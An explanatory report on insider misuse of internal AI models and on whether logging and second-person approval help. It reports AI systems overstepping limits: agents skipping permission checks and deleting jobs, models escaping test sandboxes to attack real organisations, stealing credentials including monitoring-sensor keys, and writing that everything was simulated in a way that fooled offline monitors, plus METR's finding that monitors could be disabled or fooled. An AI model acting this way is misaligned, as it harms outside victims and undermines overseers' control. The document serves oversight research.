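These samples can't show what share of all incidents insiders cause, because they include only cases in which an insider was caught. Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a better estimate. The 2024 edition covered 10,626 confirmed breaches and attributed 35% to internal actors, a category that includes employees, contractors and interns. But 73% of those internal breaches were errors, such as sending data to the wrong person. Deliberate acts by insiders therefore made up at most about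 9% of all breaches (0.35 × 0.27).

The internal share had been 20% in the previous edition. Verizon attributed part of the change to new contributors that receive legally required breach notifications, which include many mistakes that companies might otherwise not disclose. The share of breaches attributed to insiders can therefore rise sharply without any change in how insiders behave.

Even the 9% is a poor guide to misuse of AI models, because Verizon counts a breach when data has reached someone who should not have it. A researcher who asks a helpful-only model how to attack a hospital, and tells nobody, might not appear in such statistics.

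### What the missing cases could hide

Court records and surveys miss insiders who are never detected. Kwon and Casper point out that public AI products generate outside signals, such as users' complaints and journalists' reports, while internal use generates none. Outsiders therefore depend on the company to find and disclose a case. A company that suffers a theft may want to sue the thief or the rival who benefited, but it has little reason to tell anyone about an employee who makes a harmful request to a model and does nothing with the answer.

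The recorded cases also overrepresent familiar motives. Most involve carelessness or money, and someone who wants to cause mass casualties may behave differently from an embezzler. Some of the AI cases are still accusations by companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, so the record can also overstate insider misuse.

The absence of public cases provides little reassurance, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people have each had access to powerful unreleased models for two years, or 10,000 person-years in total. If every case of misuse became public, a rate of 0.03% per person per year would produce three public cases on average, with about a 5% chance of none. If there were none, the true rate would probably be below 0.03%.

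But if only one case in 20 became public, the absence of public cases would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%, or about 30 cases a year. At 2% a year, there would be about 200 cases over the two years, and ten would become public on average. So 2% looks too high for deliberate misuse unless companies detect or disclose almost none of it. These rates don't measure harm, and one severe case could matter more than 30 trivial ones.

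### How a strong model could replace accomplices

Delaney and colleagues argue that internal models amplify insider threats because they are worth stealing and because they can greatly increase the damage one person does. The second reason matters most for interactive access.

Large crimes often need several kinds of skill. Someone who wants to break into a power company's network may need one person to find a flaw, another to write the code that exploits it and a third to hide the intrusion. Each recruit can refuse, make a mistake or go to the police. Even Ding's badge trick created a witness, because the colleague who scanned the badge told Google that Ding had asked for the favour.

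Suppose a plan needs four accomplices, and each independently has a 25% chance of exposing it. The chance that all four keep quiet is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If a model can do the work of three of them, leaving only one who could expose the plan, the chance of secrecy rises to 75%. These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend much on them.

A laboratory employee has earlier access and faces weaker safeguards than an outsider with the same intentions, and may also know which sessions the company reviews. The argument is even stronger for executives, who can give orders to staff as well as to models.

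Much of the capability needed for computer intrusion already exists. Delaney and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws on its own, including flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The agents that escaped from tests this year also needed no human attacker to direct them. So a model can supply intrusion skills that an insider lacks. It is still an inference, though a plausible one, that an employee could carry out a long, destructive campaign from inside a laboratory without anyone noticing.

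The public evidence on biology is weaker. Anthropic's virology trial with Mythos Preview tested written protocols, which still have to work in a laboratory. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt tasks resembling steps in making a virus, either with AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

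That result should reassure people about novices using mid-2025 models. It is much less informative about a trained biologist using a far stronger model with no refusals, the case that worries supporters of the approval view. Nobody has publicly shown that such a person could make a dangerous pathogen alone, but a laboratory would be unwise to wait until someone does.

Models can't yet replace every accomplice. They can't scan a badge or handle a sample, and people who sell dangerous materials may ask questions. Other insiders never needed an accomplice, as Edward Snowden showed at the US National Security Agency. A model therefore helps most with plans that mostly require expert knowledge and computer work. If the company saves the session, the transcript could partly replace the testimony an accomplice might have given.

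### What IAPS wants developers to report

Better estimates would require information that only the companies have. In their guide for IAPS, Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report on insiders' means, motive and opportunity. The table lists the main indicators.

| Factor | What developers would report | What it would help estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Trials of whether internal models help experts with biological, chemical or cyber attacks more than public models do; scores on tests of dangerous knowledge; how reliably models refuse harmful requests from authorised staff | How much harm one insider could add |
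| Motive | Background checks for high-risk roles; security violations, malicious or not; how the company handles worrying behaviour, and how many people it flags | How many insiders might misuse a model |
| Opportunity | Rules and approximate headcounts for prompting, fine-tuning and access to weights; the number of people with less restricted versions; monitoring and approvals; defences against manipulation of staff; security tests and past breaches | How easily misuse could go unnoticed |

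Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of means to weaken as models improve. They trust arguments about opportunity most when testers regularly try to defeat the controls. A serious, unforeseen incident should prompt a new safety argument. A developer whose old argument no longer holds would have 14 days to submit a full update.

Most of this information would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because describing the controls publicly could help an insider evade them. That is a sensible precaution, but there would still be little data for public debate unless regulators published totals.

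The motive indicators are the hardest to interpret. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety if the vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong. But a company that hardly looks for worrying behaviour would also flag few people. A regulator would need to know how hard the company had looked before treating a low number as reassuring.

### What this means for the three views

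The potential severity of misuse supports requiring approval more than its frequency does. Alzabarah's lookups are the best precedent, since an approver would have had reason to ask why an engineer needed a dissident's phone number. The thefts are weaker precedents. Ding, for example, used files his job allowed him to see, and a colleague would probably have approved a request for them.

The evidence for the logging view is mixed. Investigators used stored records to reconstruct Ding's uploads, and a review exposed the copying that xAI alleges, but in both cases the files had already left the company. Ding's employer logged file transfers, but this did not deter him.

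Supporters of free access can fairly say that nobody has documented the kind of misuse that would justify burdening thousands of researchers. But their reliance on vetting looks weak, because a background check at hiring can't detect a motive that develops later. Google hired Ding three years before he began to steal, and the saboteurs in CERT's study often acted after something went wrong at work.

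The most useful new data would be the number of people who can use each type of internal model and every confirmed case of misuse, including harmless ones. Companies would also need to measure how much misuse they miss. They could ask trusted staff to stage misuse without warning the reviewers, then count how many attempts the reviewers caught. Charnock and colleagues describe a partial precedent, in which David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

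Suppose reviewers found two real cases of misuse in a year. The true number would be around ten if they caught 20% of staged attempts, or two or three if they caught 80%. For this estimate to hold, the staged attempts would have to resemble what a real insider might try, and two cases would still leave a wide margin of error. Comparing internal models with public ones would show how much insiders could gain from an unreleased model.

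## What happened when internal use went unrecorded

Companies cannot count misuse they cannot see. Anthropic disclosed four episodes in which it had not seen what people or models were doing with its systems, three in its August 2026 Risk Report and one in a post on 30 July 2026. No one has shown that a malicious employee took part in any of them. The company's records differed between episodes, and so did what it could find out afterwards.

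Internal use can leave no record, an unread record or a reviewed record. Without a record, the company depends on people's memories and visible damage. If the record is unread, an investigator can still open it later. If it is reviewed, a person or program has already checked it for something in particular. A record reviewed for one danger can still be unread for another. For example, a monitor that looks for sabotage by a model may miss an employee's questions about a pathogen.

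### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic uses outside contractors to converse with its models and rate their answers. In May 2025 it first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms the contractors used until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic conceded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

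The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic, so no warning reached a reviewer. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, but no one had read them.

Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

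This is a fairly good result for a company that had received no warnings for eleven months. It is also relevant to the privacy objection to logging, because people read only 92 transcripts from a very large archive and a program scanned the rest. An employer could search its staff's sessions the same way without letting managers browse them.

The search was weaker for insiders. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A red-teaming label is therefore poor evidence of innocence. If the 30 sampled transcripts came from the 378 the model had flagged, any particular flagged transcript had only about an 8% chance of being included (30 ÷ 378). If five of the 378 had been malicious, the chance of reading at least one would have been about 34%. As The Next Web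 describes it, the review also did not cover the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, which are the most relevant to questions about employees.

Anthropic thinks the lapse very probably caused no real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It assumes that serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi disagrees, arguing that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single conversation might solve. If that is right, a review has to catch individual conversations as well as long campaigns, and a misjudged transcript matters more.

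The missing warnings also led Anthropic to underestimate its own risks. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and listed real-time classifiers among its protections. It has since raised that rating to "low" and admitted that it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It also said the discovery made it more likely that it has similar problems it does not know about.

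### The contractors' key

The second lapse happened on the same kind of platform. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They had used it for unassigned work. This access had been possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Claude Mythos Preview, which ran without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

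The company responded quickly after the tip, but the logs had existed throughout and no review of them had exposed the contractors. Once staff knew where to look, they could read what the contractors had asked, and on that basis the company judged the risk to be low. The contractors had not reached the model's weights or any customer's data.

Logs also help investigators assess possible distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement on high-risk tasks. An investigator could therefore learn something useful just by counting the contractors' sessions, but would have to read their content to rule out help with a weapon.

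Some attacks are visible only across many sessions. Anthropic says several attackers were using a customer's stolen account or key, and it caught them only by comparing requests over time, because no single request looked harmful. This is one reason it is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days when they use its most capable models.

### Agents that left no record

The case of the deleted computing jobs is the only one of the four with no record at all. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was neither logging nor automatically monitoring this employee's use of AI. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of these agents deleted a large number of jobs.

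People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks this was an accident and that the agent meant to remove only jobs it had started itself, but the company has no record to confirm this. The employee can presumably remember the original task, but that does not help much, because the employee did not order any deletions and was not watching the agents that the first agent had started.

The explanation is plausible, and deleting jobs would be a clumsy way to pursue a harmful goal. But the deletions were easy to notice. If an agent had read files it did not need, or slightly altered an experiment's results, nobody would have had a reason to investigate. The number of such cases a company knows about is therefore a poor guide to the total.

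Anthropic says it now has controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. When it published the August report, its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive clusters. Partly in response, the company aims to have central records for critical AI development by January 2027.

### Test runs that nobody had read

In the fourth episode, the records were excellent, but hardly anyone had looked at them. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, another company, built some of these exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

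Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cyber tests only because OpenAI disclosed a similar problem on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all cyber tests that day. By the next day they had found three such incidents, the earliest from April.

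- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further in.
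- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Two of the three organisations had not noticed the attacks, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. So for up to three months, as far as the victims and Anthropic knew, the only evidence of the attacks was in files that nobody had opened. Staff later searched those files in two days.

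The company later admitted that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the event. According to ai.rud.is's reading, all of the incidents happened in traffic that Anthropic's main monitor sampled at a rate of 0.2%. The low sampling rate may not have been the main problem, because each run involved many hours of work. If a run had 500 steps and the monitor sampled them independently, it would have had about a 63% chance of reading at least one (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰). But a single step of an attack looks normal in a test that consists of attacking computers. A reviewer would have needed the network logs or a longer stretch of the transcript to see that the target was outside the exercise.

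The review also missed an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The office of Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic to ask which models and dates the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that there had been only three incidents. Anthropic could not affirm this, and it disclosed the additional incident in a longer assessment (Anthropic, 2026). The July search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent had overlooked a set of them. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR.

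Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A program looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for a closer look. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* fairly called it a forensic exercise. Few organisations could search so much text without AI reviewers. Still, the wider search shows that "reviewed" can mean different levels of scrutiny. By late July, Anthropic had reported in good faith on a collection that included the January transcripts.

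The delays also suggest how long a laboratory should keep its internal logs. The January run was about seven months old when staff found it, and the first unfiltered conversations with contractors were at least eleven months old. If Anthropic had deleted internal transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the evidence of the January attack and most of the contractors' conversations before it knew it needed them.

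### Reading the same record twice

A full transcript lets investigators revise their conclusions. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that judgement, and its researchers thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had been reckless about possible harm. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what it had written. The company also reported in the later assessment that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

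The researchers reached this view partly by resampling. They restarted the model from a chosen point in a transcript, changed the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they strengthened the evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model had looked like the best behaved of the three because it stopped by itself, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

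There is no transcript for the agent that deleted the jobs, so nobody can restart it from one. A complete transcript would matter just as much to a person accused of misusing a model.

Automated reviewers can still misjudge a complete record. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Live monitors that block an action before it happens reliably caught this sort of behaviour. A set of offline monitors that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated and the monitor also classified it that way. A human insider could presumably try to mislead a monitor similarly by describing a harmful request as a test.

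Sometimes an outside organization holds the record of what a model did. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times and deliberately allowed internet access. Models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took the other two. In its mid-August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models partly because of this case, although it had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

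### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The disclosure that prompted Anthropic's search concerned a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into OpenAI's systems and then into Hugging Face's. OpenAI said it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and that the models included a pre-release one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. An unreleased model therefore caused damage outside OpenAI, although no employee had asked it to.

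Hugging Face had good records of its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. It traced the start to a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes users' uploads. The agent then gained higher privileges and moved through the internal network.

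OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gave the extent of the damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these were credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Such credentials might let an intruder interfere with the monitoring, which is why separate custody of logs matters.

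Two independent firms published reports on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

Casar's office says that an OpenAI team saw unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but that nobody escalated it as a serious matter. The evidence therefore existed, and someone had read part of it. OpenAI (2026) lists better monitoring and alerting among its remedies, along with closer monitoring of the models' reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents. The central process seems the most relevant to the May failure, because the team that sees an odd result is often not the one that would recognise it as an intrusion.

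Meta has also said that its models broke into real systems during pre-release testing. So at least three large developers had this problem within a few months of each other.

### What METR found inside four companies

METR had looked at the companies' monitoring before any of this became public. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to private information about how the companies used them. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour by AI agents, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

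The study's main concern was what METR calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. That is reassuring only if something prompts an investigation. An outsider's tip, a large number of deleted jobs and another company's announcement prompted investigation at Anthropic.

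METR's most direct evidence came from the researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors from inside the company. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Today's models have to work through hard problems in written reasoning, which a company can read, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for a model to do the same.

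That qualification does not apply to a laboratory's own staff. An employee can plan in their head or on paper at home, and a monitor will see only the prompts they eventually type. The test is therefore more worrying as evidence about human insiders than about models. However, it involved an unusually skilled person with three weeks and permission to fail, which a real insider would not have.

According to thezvi, the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring system cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases. Without a filter like this, researchers would have too many alerts to review. At the time of the August report, they were reading about 50 cases a week by hand.

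### Whether a second approver would have helped

Prior approval could have changed some of these outcomes, but only where someone made a request that an approver could question. The answers in the table are judgements about what an approver would plausibly have known at the time.

| Episode | What an approver would have seen | Likely effect of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' chats without filters | Probably nothing, because the filters had never worked on these platforms | Small, unless permission to run without filters had to be renewed |
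| Contractors' key | Nothing, because the contractors went around the normal route | None from the approval itself; some if the system rejected any user without a grant |
| Agents on the sensitive cluster | An open-ended task on sensitive machines by someone whose use left no log | Possibly large |
| Anthropic's test runs | A routine test, apparently without internet access | Very small |
| OpenAI's test | An internal test in an environment meant to be sealed | Very small |

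The incident with the agents on the cluster is the best argument for requiring a second person's approval. A colleague who had to approve the task might well have asked why it was so open-ended or why nobody would be recording it, but probably would not have known about the old instructions that let the agents skip permission checks. But turning on the log alone would have let Anthropic check what the agent was trying to do.

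An expiry date would probably have helped more with the contractors' chats than an approver's judgement. If every exemption from the biological filters had lapsed after a month, somebody would have had to ask for this one again and would have found out that it covered 50,000 people.

The test runs are harder to use as an argument for approval. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the machines were offline, so a second person reading the request would have believed it too. Someone needed to try the connection before the test began, and Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. At OpenAI, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, which an approver could hardly have asked about. A second person would have been more useful there in late May, when a team was looking at the odd communication and needed someone else to say that it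 mattered.

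## Does a second person prevent misuse?

Nobody has published a trial of second-person approval for sessions with AI models. The closest evidence comes from armed forces, intelligence agencies, hospitals and software projects, which have long required two people for some tasks. Most of the careful measurements concern honest mistakes, because people who misuse a system try to hide it. These measurements are still useful, since a checker who overlooks a colleague's honest mistake is unlikely to notice well-disguised misuse.

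### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces use a strict two-person rule. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires units to mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present for any work on a weapon or its critical parts. Units must report a violation whenever someone alone in a zone could have tampered, even if nothing happened. A person may use a lavatory inside the zone alone if it gives no access to the weapon.

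The second person has to do more than witness the work. Both members of the team must know the task's safety requirements, have completed the training, and be able to spot a wrong step promptly, and they must stop any they see at once. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* likewise calls for technical knowledge and a position from which the person can detect a wrong operation, so an expert who can't see the work doesn't qualify.

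Several other measures support the rule, and a laboratory that adopts only the second signature leaves out most of them. Both people must pass the Personnel Reliability Program, a Department of Defense screening scheme that emphasises allegiance, integrity and trustworthiness. Two people with only interim certification may not pair up, and the guard who controls the entrance can't be the second person for someone inside. Seals reveal tampering, and the people who store and count unused seals may not install them. At missile sites, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains.

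Even the full system failed in August 2007, when airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, thinking they were unarmed. Several people should have checked the missiles at different stages, but they shared the airmen's mistaken belief. One member of the aircrew checked only the missiles under the other wing, which really were unarmed. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised that the warheads had left their bunker.

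In other lapses, colleagues tolerated violations they knew about. The Associated Press reported in 2013 that the Air Force had twice that year punished launch officers for leaving a blast door open while a crewmate slept. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of launch officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests, or had known about the cheating and kept quiet. People who work long shifts together may become more willing to protect each other than to enforce the rules.

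Nobody is publicly known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon or set one off without authority. The two-person rule is probably part of the reason, but so are the guards, fences and electronic locks.

### Snowden and the NSA

Edward Snowden administered computer systems for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii as a contractor. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Defense Daily's *Gen. Alexander Vows New Security Measures In Wake Of Snowden Affair* reported that he could move files freely because he was responsible for a SharePoint site, a shared store of documents. The Washington Times (2013) reported that about 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors, had the same kind of access.

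In February 2014 the NSA told Congress that a civilian colleague had typed his own password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and that Snowden had captured it. In effect, a second person had approved the access as a favour, without knowing what Snowden was planning.

Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, announced a two-person rule to a House committee on 18 June 2013. Sampson, in *This is how the NSA plans to stop the next PRISM leak*, reports that the rule would cover copying data to portable devices and resembled one the military had adopted after the WikiLeaks disclosures. A summary on LinuxSecurity describes a wider rule, under which an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. According to the summary, Alexander said the rule was already in force, though some 15,000 sites still had to be fixed. Defense Daily described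 two-person authentication for moving documents as still under consideration.

Three years later, the Inspector General checked seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had begun after the leak. The agency had only partly introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. The auditors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment at three of the four sites they visited. So even if a second person accompanied someone into the room, anybody already inside could reach the machines.

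The NSA had also promised to reduce the number of people with privileged access. It revoked some users' access and made them reapply, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily. The agency couldn't document how many it had started with, because it no longer had the spreadsheet. It told the auditors that it considered its progress "a good news story" and that no single measure could remove the threat. The second point is fair, but Government Executive (2017) quotes the auditors' conclusion that the work so far "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing insider risk.

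In July 2018 The Daily Beast reported that the NSA's inspector general had found that the agency had yet to implement the plans for multi-person access to data centres and equipment rooms. ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022) still listed the same shortcoming.

Meanwhile, secrets kept getting out. Nghia Pho, an NSA developer, took classified material home until March 2015, and Harold Martin, a contractor, did so until the FBI arrested him in August 2016. That month a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established how it got them. In 2017 Reality Winner, another contractor, printed a secret report and mailed it to a news site. A two-person rule for portable drives or server rooms does little to stop someone from taking a printout. But the NSA's records showed that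 six people had printed the report and that one of them had emailed the news site, and the FBI arrested her within days of learning about the leak.

These leaks are a poor test of a fully working two-person rule, because the NSA never had one. They are better evidence of how slow adoption can be. The NSA had a large budget and a very public reason to act, but it still hadn't finished putting the rule in place after five years. Outsiders should therefore be cautious when a laboratory has only announced such a rule.

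Under a different NSA procedure with a narrower purpose, one of 22 trained people had to approve a phone number before an analyst could search for it in the agency's database of American phone records. The analyst had to document a reasonable suspicion of a link to foreign terrorism, and the Department of Justice sampled the searches every 90 days. NSA deputy director Chris Inglis said at the hearing recorded in *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing* that fewer than 300 numbers had been approved. Conditions for this kind of review were about as favourable as they get, because the approvers had few requests, a written standard and one specific action to judge.

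Yet in 2009 the court that supervised the programme had found that an automated system was comparing new phone records with a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which only about 1,900 had met the required standard. These comparisons bypassed the approvers, so careful review of the requests they received could not prevent them. A laboratory could easily repeat this mistake if it required approval for researchers' sessions but not for the agents they start.

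### Double-checking children's medicines

Children's hospitals commonly have two nurses check a medicine before one of them gives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) studied this practice in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards. A reviewer who didn't know which doses two nurses had checked then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

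The researchers distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse verifies the dose without cues from the first. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, such as the expected answer.

The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed 93.5% of these checks, 3,296 (92.5%) in the primed way and only 36 (1.0%) independently. They skipped or failed to complete the other 231.

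The required checks had no clear benefit. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. The potential severity of errors didn't clearly change either. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to measure how well those work, so it is mainly evidence against primed checks.

Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital made the check optional. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses than for the rest, and errors were potentially less serious. A nurse who asks for help with an unfamiliar drug may get more attention from a colleague than one who needs a routine signature. But nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful generally, and an observational study can't fully separate the two explanations.

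*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, suggests why primed checks become the norm. Two nurses had to sign, but the wards were short of staff and time, and many of the medicines were familiar. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and the habit is hard to break because that is usually true.

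The wider research is also inconclusive. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of missed doses where staff double-checked. But it cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review did not define independent checking or investigate whether nurses did it.

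Another systematic review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before hearing what the first nurse concluded. A laboratory could copy this fairly easily. Its software could show the approver the requested model, the settings and the entry in the register of experiments, and ask what level of access the experiment needs. The approver would see the researcher's justification only after answering.

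Checking less may also help. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian units, found that double-checks during drug preparation detected errors better when staff limited them to high-alert drugs than when they checked everything. This is weak evidence, since the units may have differed in other ways, but it fits the case for sorting models by risk before deciding which sessions need approval.

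### Code review

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change before it goes into a shared program. Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius found in 2009 that about 75% of the defects reviewers caught did not affect the software's visible behavior. Most of these defects made the code harder to understand or change. Much of what a reviewer contributes is therefore useful but has little to do with preventing harm.

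How carefully reviewers check also matters. Shane McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied review coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed, and participation, how actively people took part, in three large open-source projects. Signs of poor participation included changes that reviewers approved without discussion or too quickly to have read properly. They estimated that poor coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per component after release, and poor participation with up to five. A laboratory that reports only the percentage of sessions with an approval would be measuring coverage but not participation.

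Security flaws are especially easy to miss. Anne Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all of them, and a fifth of the developers found none. In a later experiment with 150 developers, Larissa Braz and colleagues (2022) found that telling reviewers to look for security problems made them about eight times as likely to find one. Adding a checklist brought no clear improvement. An approver should therefore know that the job includes looking for misuse as well as confirming that the request makes technical sense.

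A patient attacker can also become the trusted colleague. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a compression program included in many Linux systems. Other accounts, which probably belonged to the same operation, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in 2024 released versions with a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had not been reviewing the change, discovered the backdoor because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

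### Approval fatigue

The most relevant recent numbers are about people who supervise AI agents. Claude Code traditionally asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate doesn't show how often users catch dangerous commands, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5%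 when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

If the approvers in the earlier worked example caught only 13.6% of bad requests, the yearly chance of a successful misuse would fall from 87% to about 83%. Beyond that small reduction, the approvers would add little more than a record of who approved each request.

That figure may not apply directly to a laboratory. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was arguing for an automated checker to replace these requests, so it had an interest in a poor human score. A researcher who sees three requests a week is also in a very different position from a programmer who sees hundreds a day. Still, the fall during a session suggests that volume is a large part of the problem.

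The same users are more critical of larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Many probably do so because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger, but they must at least be reading the plan. One request that describes a whole experiment may therefore get a better review than 50 requests for its separate steps.

People also remove checks that annoy them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off permission requests for shell commands. A laboratory's researchers should not be able to switch off approval, but they could press for standing exemptions or longer grants. A rise in exemptions would be an early sign that the rule is weakening.

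### What a useful approval needs

Five conditions recur in these cases. The table applies each to a colleague who must approve a research session before the researcher has written any prompts.

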